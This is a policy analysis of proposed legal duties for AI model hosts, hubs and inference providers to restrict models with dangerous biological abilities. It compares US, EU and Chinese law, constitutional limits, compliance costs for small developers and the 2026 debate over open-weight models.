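Biological risk was one of the main concerns of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill from December 2024. It would have created a Commerce Department office to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to oversee data centres and cloud companies as well as developers. Because its sponsors wanted to control the computing power behind very large models, a provider running a small model on a few machines would have had no new duty. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

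California's SB 1047, from the same year, would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous.

California's AB 853, enacted in 2025, is the closest existing law to a biological misuse duty on model hubs, though it concerns labelling. It defines a "GenAI system hosting platform" as a website or application that offers a generative system's source code or weights for download. From January 2027, such a platform may not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required origin markings in the images, video and audio it makes. A biological duty could take the same form, barring hubs from knowingly offering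 models with dangerous biological abilities. These abilities are harder to check for than markings, which a platform can easily check by running the model once.

California's SB 243 requires operators of "companion" chatbots to have a procedure for preventing them from producing content that encourages suicide. The duty applies to whoever offers the chatbot to users, whether or not that company trained the underlying model. Legislators have thus accepted that a model's operator can have a duty regarding what the model tells people.

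Colorado's 2024 AI Act bound deployers as well as developers, but it defined deployers as businesses using AI to decide on matters such as jobs and loans. A host duty that borrowed this definition would exclude nearly every inference provider. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

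### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its recitals list help with biological weapons among the risks.

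Kimi K2.5 would still be below the threshold. But the European Commission can designate a smaller model after considering its benchmark results, number of users and other factors, and it can also raise or lower the threshold. Of the frontier laws described here, only the EU's would let a regulator cover a capable small model without new legislation.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to prepare the technical documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk or they charge for access. A general-purpose developer who restricted sharing in the way NTI recommends for riskier biological tools would also lose it, because the licence would no longer be open. The law therefore slightly penalises such developers for being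 careful about who gets the weights.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The biology training described earlier took about 1.2 × 10^19, so somebody could repeat it more than 100,000 times before becoming a provider. This threshold makes sense for finding companies that have in effect built a new model, but it is no use for judging whether a change has made the model more dangerous.

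Under the guidelines, if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider and the repository is not. A host can become the provider in one unusual case, when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and the host builds the model into a system that it sells there anyway. Most biological tools fall outside the rules, because the guidelines' test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and the act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

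A hub's duties come mainly from a different law, the Digital Services Act. It protects a hosting service from liability for what users upload unless the service knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. Hubs must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain removals to the uploader. Authorities may not impose a general duty to monitor uploads. A hosting service must also tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. Rules on biological misuse would need a similar reporting duty.

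The Digital Services Act's notice system works only for content that some law makes illegal. No EU law makes it illegal to publish a model because of its biological ability, so a notice about a genome model would create no duty to remove it. If EU legislators wrote a list of restricted models, the Act would provide most of the means to enforce it. The Act fits inference providers less well, because the answers they send are not information that their users uploaded.

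### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative services to the public in mainland China, and expressly cover services offered through an API. They apply whether or not the provider helped train the model, so they bind an inference provider that runs another firm's open-weight model for the public.

Such a provider must stop illegal content it finds, correct the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service illegally, the provider must warn or cut off the user, keep records and report. Services able to influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the government. The measures do not cover a university that develops a model but offers no public service. They resemble in form the strong version of the proposal, which places duties on whoever runs the model.

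Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video, require app stores to check that a deep synthesis service has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove services that break the rules. These provisions were written for apps, and it is unclear whether they cover a site that offers bare model weights, such as ModelScope.

The 2024 security requirements from China's standards committee concentrate on political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy rather than biosecurity. They show that a state can make thousands of hosts filter their models' answers, and that it may use this power to filter political content. Chinese developers also publish model weights abroad, where China's duties on services have no effect.

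### Published weights and free speech

A U.S. law imposing this duty on hosts would face a constitutional challenge, and the outcome would depend on the kind of host. The main precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court allowed the government to regulate what the program did, as distinct from what it communicated, so long as the burden on speech was not much greater than necessary.

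Model weights fit the second half of that reasoning better than the first. Nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers, but anyone with a suitable computer can run them. However, researchers study published weights, and a developer could argue that publishing them communicates its results. No appellate court appears to have decided the question.

Challengers would probably focus on the trigger, because a rule that applies to a model based on what it can tell people about pathogens looks like a rule about subject matter, which courts examine far more strictly. The government's best answer may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice. But that ban covered only people who knowingly worked with named organisations. A gate that delays a model's release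 to everyone is much broader and looks more like a restraint on publication.

A filter at an inference provider seems easier to defend, since the weights stay public and the provider is selling a service. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other judges may disagree, and users have their own interest in receiving lawful information. A law limited to operational help with weapons would be much easier to defend than one covering virology in general.

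### Immunity for intermediaries

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. A hub that receives a model from a developer has a good argument that the model is such information, so a state that fined hubs for failing to remove listed models might lose in court. Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, and Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exception to Section 230 into a federal host duty.

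Section 230 immunity fits an inference provider poorly. It covers only content that comes from others, and a service loses it by helping to create the content. A provider arguably does so when it runs a model to generate an answer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that they do not think it protects generative AI. A reseller that passes text along unchanged has a better claim to immunity, but the courts have not settled either case.

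States can also regulate what a model host does as a business. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let a city forbid home-rental sites to take bookings for unregistered properties, because the rule concerned the sites' own transactions and did not require them to monitor listings. By the same reasoning, courts should be more likely to uphold a duty to check customers before selling them access than a duty to take models down.

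### What a host must know

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. Under such a law, booksellers would sell only books they had read. A hub hosting hundreds of thousands of models it cannot inspect is in a similar position, so holding it strictly liable for carrying a dangerous one would be hard to defend.

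General awareness that somebody might misuse a model, which every inference provider has, is not enough for liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services. But federal law makes it a crime to teach another person to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a violent crime. A provider whose reviewer had read a conversation showing that intent and kept the account open would already be at serious legal risk.

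A rule that holds providers responsible only for what they know gives them a reason not to look for misuse. The law should therefore separate the duty to run a required filter from liability for injuries. A regulator could fine a provider for failing to run the filter without proving what it knew. When deciding whether a provider is liable for someone's injuries, a court should ask what it knew about the customer involved.

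Reporting to the police also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment limits searches by the government, and a private company that searches messages on government orders may count as the government's agent. American law on child abuse images avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search. A statute that made providers scan every request and pass suspicious ones to the FBI would give defendants grounds to ask courts to throw out the evidence. A duty to block requests, with reports only after an employee has reviewed the account, might hold up better, but nobody has tested it.

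### Foreign hosts

A legislature can easily write a duty for foreign hosts, as the EU does by covering services offered to people in Europe, but enforcing it against a company with no local staff or assets is much harder. In the case of TikTok, Congress instead passed a law in 2024 that forbade American app stores and internet hosting services to distribute or maintain the app while a Chinese company controlled it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

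For biology, the equivalent would be a duty on American resellers and cloud companies not to connect customers to a foreign provider that runs a listed model without a filter. Much of the traffic to Chinese models passes through resellers, so this duty could have more effect than a fine that is never collected. Customers could still open accounts directly with the foreign provider. The TikTok case depended on a foreign government's access to Americans' data, so it only partly supports a rule about what a model can output.

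### The elements of a workable clause

A clause that met these objections would define hosts by what they do rather than by whether they "deploy" or "develop" models, because many companies do both. It would apply to models on a public list, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. A government evaluator would add models to the list based on published tests of biological ability, and any model derived from a listed one would also count as listed, as proposed earlier.

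| Host | Duty for a listed model | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | Run a filter that has passed the evaluator's test; keep flagged exchanges; offer verified biologists a way through | A set number of days after listing |
| API reseller | Pass on each user's clearance level; use only providers that run the filter | The same date |
| Model hub | Restrict downloads to verified users; do the same for declared derivatives | On receiving notice of the listing |
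| Infrastructure provider | Identify customers at sign-up; no inspection of their software | On opening an account |

The core of such a law could be a single sentence: "After a model is listed, no person may offer to run it for others unless an approved filter examines each request and answer." A provider could tell from the list whether the rule applied to it, and an inspector could check compliance by sending test questions. Fines would not require proof of harm. A host that followed the rules would be protected from civil claims over a customer's misuse, unless it specifically knew what that customer was doing. Without this protection, a cautious company would refuse all biology customers.

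The statute should include the limits on the list described earlier, especially that it covers only biological ability, and should let developers appeal to a court. Each entry should expire after perhaps two years unless the evaluator renews it, because a model that seemed alarming in 2026 may later add nothing to what every textbook assistant can do.

In the United States, the clause would also need an exception to Section 230 for hubs and a statement that states may impose stricter rules. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as now written, the clause would have to name the act's emergency-order section, because that section would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would not need this reference for listed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

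## What host duties would cost small developers and small hosts

A clause like this one places no obligation on a two-person company that trains and uploads a model. But the company still needs hosts to distribute and run the model, and hosts can pass on their costs. Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for a biological host duty. American law provides little evidence either, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Any total therefore has to rest on assumptions and on estimates for other laws.

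### How the cost reaches developers

Hosts would raise their prices to cover most of any cost that grows with traffic, such as the computation for a filter, because all competing hosts would face that cost at once. The percentage increase would be largest for small models, because a filter takes as much computation to guard a small model as a large one. If a start-up spends $240,000 a year on a hosted open model, a 5% price increase would add $12,000. Higher prices would affect many start-ups, since nearly half of the founders in a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator use open-weight models in their products, as JP Schnapper-Casteras reports for the Atlantic Council.

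Hosts would also want paperwork from developers. A hub can't tell which uploads derive from a listed model without asking every uploader, so even developers of harmless models would have to fill in its forms. A host that feared liability would want test results as well, and perhaps a promise to compensate it if those results proved wrong. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an extreme version, an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation blocked it. A host under such an order would surely ask the developer for the same guarantee, which few small developers could give.

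If three hosts each asked for 60 hours of paperwork, a start-up would spend 180 hours on it, which would cost about $10,000 at $56.40 an hour. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that California's economists used that blended rate for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers for a privacy regulation.

If hosts had to pay for testing models, they would probably run the popular ones and refuse the rest. A host that keeps 20% of a model's revenue as profit must sell $250,000 of the model's output to recover the cost of a $50,000 test, and few uploaded models will earn that much. A developer whose model nobody had tested could not show that it was harmless.

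Users also have to prove who they are before they can download a model on the restricted list, and some will choose an unlisted model instead. A famous laboratory can manage without them, but a new company depends on its first few hundred users for bug reports and for evidence of use to show investors. Losing users may be the greatest burden on a small developer with a listed model, but nobody has measured this loss.

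### What binding developers would cost

Current American frontier AI laws cost small developers nothing. *SB 53 FAQs* explains that a training run above the law's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, which no early-stage start-up can pay. Host duties would leave small developers slightly worse off than these laws do. They would be easier on small developers only when compared with a developer duty that covered capable models of any size.

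Published estimates of what such a duty might cost vary widely. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a frontier developer. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of an early draft of the EU's duties on general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office for a "high-risk" AI system, meaning a product for a sensitive use.

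| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's economists | One firm's risk assessments under a privacy regulation | 120 hours, or about $6,800 |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $60,000 to $158,000 at California's hourly rate |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, each later year | 280 to 1,600 hours, or $16,000 to $90,000 |
| Germany's statistical office | One high-risk system in the EU | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year |
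| The Future Society | One model trained with 10^24 operations | About €824,000 |

Rinehart's figures are weak evidence because they are language model guesses about legal work, and legislators have since amended the bill. In earlier work, he found that language models often predicted higher continuing costs than official estimates did. He suspects the official estimates are too low, but the language models' estimates could equally be too high.

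The Future Society based its estimates on interviews, salaries and the costs of similar rules in other industries. It assumed five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documents and quality management. It concluded that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations and 0.07% at 10^26. The estimated cost rises only from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million while the computation grows a hundredfold.

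The 1.34% estimate is also too low for a small company. The Future Society counted €41.4 million of labour for a model of any size, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A small team that spent €2 million on staff, plus the €19 million that The Future Society allows for chips and other hardware, would face a compliance cost of about 4% of that total. For a biological tool like RoseTTAFold, which cost about $10,000 to train, complying with the same rules would cost about 80 times as much as the training.

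The start-up in the example pays about $22,000 a year under host duties, compared with at least $60,000 in the first year if it owed something like the RAISE Act's duties itself. That saving disappears if each of its three hosts demands a separate $50,000 test, so the claim that host duties spare small developers depends heavily on one evaluator testing each model once and every host accepting the result.

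### A fixed cost on hosts of different sizes

Suppose complying with a host duty costs $2 million a year. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five reviewers, who cost $750,000 at $150,000 each. Another $500,000 might pay for maintaining and testing the classifier, $400,000 for lawyers and audits, and $350,000 for customer verification.

| Host's yearly revenue | Share that $2 million takes |
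|---|---|
| $1 million | 200% |
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

The host with $10 million in revenue would have to raise its prices by 20% to keep its profit, even if no customer left. But customers would leave, because a program that calls an open model through one host can usually switch to another with little work. If the host kept its prices the same, a 10% profit of $1 million would become a $1 million loss. The largest host could cover the cost of the duties with a price rise too small for customers to notice.

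Some of the costs grow with a host's size, since a bigger host has more alarms to review. The hypothetical provider with 10 million biology requests a day needed about a hundred reviewers, or $15 million a year at the same salary. With the fixed costs, the total is $17 million, which is still only 0.17% of $10 billion. The small host's share is more than a hundred times as large.

Some hosts that people call small could afford this. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, write that cheap Chinese models are already benefiting the inference companies Baseten and Fireworks and the resellers OpenRouter and Requesty. They add that the payments company Stripe was in talks in July to buy OpenRouter for $10 billion. The hosts in danger are more likely to be regional cloud companies, university computing centres and volunteer-run hubs with no revenue.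 Five reviewers would have equalled more than half of Civitai's staff in 2023.

If such hosts close or stop offering open models, the remaining hosts have less competition and can charge more. Small developers would then pay part of the fixed costs too, but later and less directly than they would pay the cost of running a filter.

In 2024, the Commerce Department asked for comments on how its proposed identity checks for cloud customers would affect small businesses, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. No final rule seems to have followed, so the effect remains unknown.

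### Exemptions, shared tools and safe harbours

Legislators have several ways to reduce the burden on the $10 million host.

| Measure | Effect on the $10 million host | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Size exemption | Removes the whole $2 million | A misuser can choose an exempt host |
| Shared classifier | Removes most of the $500,000 for the classifier | Review, legal work and identity checks; every host has the same blind spots |
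| Public list of covered models | Removes nearly everything if the host runs no listed model | Models that nobody has tested yet; the listed ones may bring in most of the traffic |
| Safe harbour | Cuts the legal risk and the need for guarantees from developers | Hosts may do the minimum and stop looking for misuse |

One customer of a tiny host could do as much damage through biological misuse as one customer of Google, so a size exemption makes less sense here than for harms that grow with the size of the business, such as pollution. An exemption would also reveal which hosts run listed models without a filter. In the earlier estimate of coverage, binding more hosts stopped more attempts than improving the classifier did, and an exemption would bind fewer hosts. It would discourage growth as well, because a host that outgrew the exemption would suddenly owe $2 million.

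It would be better to exempt small hosts from the expensive parts of the duty but still require them to run the filter. A public body could maintain a classifier and a review desk for all of them to use. If that cost $4 million a year and hosting revenue came to $20 billion, a levy of 0.02% on every host would pay for it. The host with $10 million in revenue would pay a $2,000 levy and perhaps $300,000 to install the filter and check customers. The total would be about 3% of its revenue, which it could probably survive.

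A safe harbour protects a host from liability for what its customers do, provided the host takes set steps. American copyright law has one for hosts that promptly take down material after a complaint. This gives hosts little reason to defend the uploader, and GitHub initially took down youtube-dl under this system. A safe harbour for biology should therefore also protect a host that leaves an unlisted model up. Otherwise the host's safest course is to remove anything that looks doubtful.

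### Why cautious hosts remove too much

Suppose a model earns its host $500 a year, and the host would owe a $1 million fine if the model turned out to be dangerous. The host expects to lose money by keeping the model if it thinks the chance of a fine is above one in 2,000. For a model that earns $20 a year, the threshold is one in 50,000. Hosts would remove rarely used models first, including most academic ones, since those earn them almost nothing.

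Private companies have behaved much like this under other rules. In 2018, Congress passed a law that made websites liable for promoting or facilitating prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its whole personals section, most of which had nothing to do with prostitution, saying it could not risk its other services. In 2025, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies questioned some of them, though it later began restoring the free ones. Civitai imposed a similar blanket ban under pressure from payment processors.

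In these cases, the host risked losing its whole business over a small part of its content and had no quick way to find out which items were acceptable. Without that threat, hosts often remove too little, as Hugging Face did with its celebrity deepfake models. A heavy penalty for breaching a vague duty would probably cause much more over-removal than a modest fine for failing to restrict access to a model on a published list.

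A government can also leave rules vague on purpose. Dean Ball, who leads policy work at OpenAI, wrote in July that he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone who used Chinese models rather than ban the models, according to Weber and Renbarger. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, called using uncertainty this way completely unacceptable. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to tell it what an unclear rule allows, while a small host would be more likely to drop the model.

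### University laboratories

Academic developers of biological tools would also have to keep a service running for years. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises NTI's managed-access scheme but doubts that the laboratories that build most new tools will adopt it. The writer, who serves on promotion committees, says that such committees took years to give credit for open-source software. Most still would not give credit for a managed-access release, so a young scientist who restricts a tool would do more work and get less credit for it.

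The work of managing access also continues after the grant ends. At invented but fairly ordinary prices, renting one graphics chip at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900 a year, and a tenth of the time of a technician paid $120,000 a year costs $12,000. Ten years of managed access to one tool would then come to about $339,000, perhaps thirty times what the training cost, while the laboratory could post the weights on a hub for free.

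A host duty could help here because the hub, not the laboratory, would check users. But a commercial hub has little reason to do this for a tool with 200 users and, given the arithmetic above, might prefer to remove it. A research funder would have to pay the hub or run a platform itself. Funders could also count a managed release as a research output when they assess grants, which would cost them almost nothing and might eventually influence promotion committees.

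### The July 2026 letters

The argument that safety rules protect large companies became a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and parts of the Trump administration again began to consider restricting Chinese models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the president to oppose the restrictions. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that this new group has about 200 member companies, and that Y Combinator, Proton, Replit and Yelp are its founding members and largest funders.

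The start-ups argued that losing Chinese models would "entrench incumbents" and be "a tax on intelligence", because American start-ups would pay more while foreign competitors could still choose any model. According to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, Suhail Doshi, founder of a member company, said a ban would immediately shut down hundreds of companies and be great for Anthropic. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel, not a hammer", meaning safeguards that would not raise costs or restrict access.

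Larger companies followed on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and IBM. They wrote that open weights create competition among clouds, chips and applications as well as model developers. They also conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had also signed but Anthropic had not.

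Both letters opposed a ban, but their economic argument also applies to host duties, which neither discussed. A safety rule has fixed costs that large companies can spread over more sales, and some of them also gain if their cheaper competitors leave the market. Sacks added that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competition. The signatories had interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips and cloud companies rent machines to run open models. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading AI companies' support was genuine.

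Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not prevent misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable models of start-ups and universities. He also doubts that open access helps defenders in biology, where an attack might be quick but a vaccine takes years.

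Amodei's point about legitimate businesses is a good argument against banning their use of open models, but not against a filter at the host, because a legitimate host can have customers who are planning misuse. A filter on a short list of models is also close to the targeted approach Godfrey asked for, although it doesn't meet his condition that safeguards should not raise costs.

The opponents of a ban prevailed at that stage, and the White House left open models out of its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

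### Cloud companies that sell their own models

Amodei also argued in August that open-weight models merely shift the concentration of power to whoever has the most computing capacity, as Fortune (2026) reported. He competes with those models, but his argument raises a serious concern about host duties. Google develops Gemini and also runs other companies' open models in its cloud. If a duty drove out small hosts, more of the developers who compete with Gemini would have to reach their customers through Google or another large cloud.

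Such a company could use safety as a pretext to slow down a competitor, by setting a stricter filter on the competitor's model than on its own or by taking months to approve it. Regulators were worried about similar conflicts before anyone proposed a biology filter. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the UK's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and feared that powerful firms could distort customers' choice of AI services.

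Host duties would shift some of the advantage from large developers to large hosts, and several companies are both. Closed laboratories would also gain, because they already run filters and would have few new costs. A rule could limit the damage by requiring each host to apply the same filter settings to all listed models, including its own, and to publish its refusals with reasons.

But a legal standard might help some small hosts. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers. If large customers choose hosts from approved lists, a small host may struggle to get on those lists now, and a certificate from a government evaluator would give it evidence that it meets the standard.

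Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face brings the same conflict to model hubs. Nvidia agreed on 3 September to pay about $12.9 billion for the company, which hosts more than three million models and has 18 million developer users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would keep supporting every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Sceptics replied that Nvidia could still make models on the hub run fastest on its own hardware. Nvidia also publishes open models, called Nemotron, so it would own the place where its competitors distribute theirs.

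Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Reuters reported in late October that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. NDTV carried the story as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

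A host duty would give the hub more power, because Nvidia would decide who counts as a verified user and how fast to process appeals. Nvidia could also easily pay the cost of complying. If the Justice Department seeks conditions on the deal, requiring equal treatment of all developers' models would be useful for biology as well as for competition.

### What supporters of host duties can reply

A host would have no duties for models it doesn't run, so a small host that finds the duty too expensive could drop the listed models and keep the rest. A volunteer hub that mostly offers translation models would lose little by doing this. A reseller such as OpenRouter, where the three most popular models in October were Chinese, would probably lose much of its business, because a list based on ability would probably include the strongest open models.

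Supporters of host duties can also argue that society would spend less if hosts did the work once than if many developers each repeated it. Suppose 30 hosts each spend $2 million a year, or $60 million in total. A direct duty that costs each developer $60,000 would reach the same total with 1,000 developers. If the law covered only the few dozen original models that matter, binding their developers would cost much less than binding hosts. If it also covered derivatives, binding developers would quickly become more expensive, since Qwen alone has more than 150,000 derivatives, and many of their makers are individuals who could not pay $60,000.

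Shared tools strengthen the supporters' case further. With the public classifier and review desk, the 30 hosts would spend perhaps $300,000 each, or $9 million together, and the levy would add $4 million. That $13 million would cover compliance for only about 217 developers at $60,000 each. But the saving depends on the government building the tools first. If a legislature passed the duty and postponed the tools, small hosts would each face the full $2 million.
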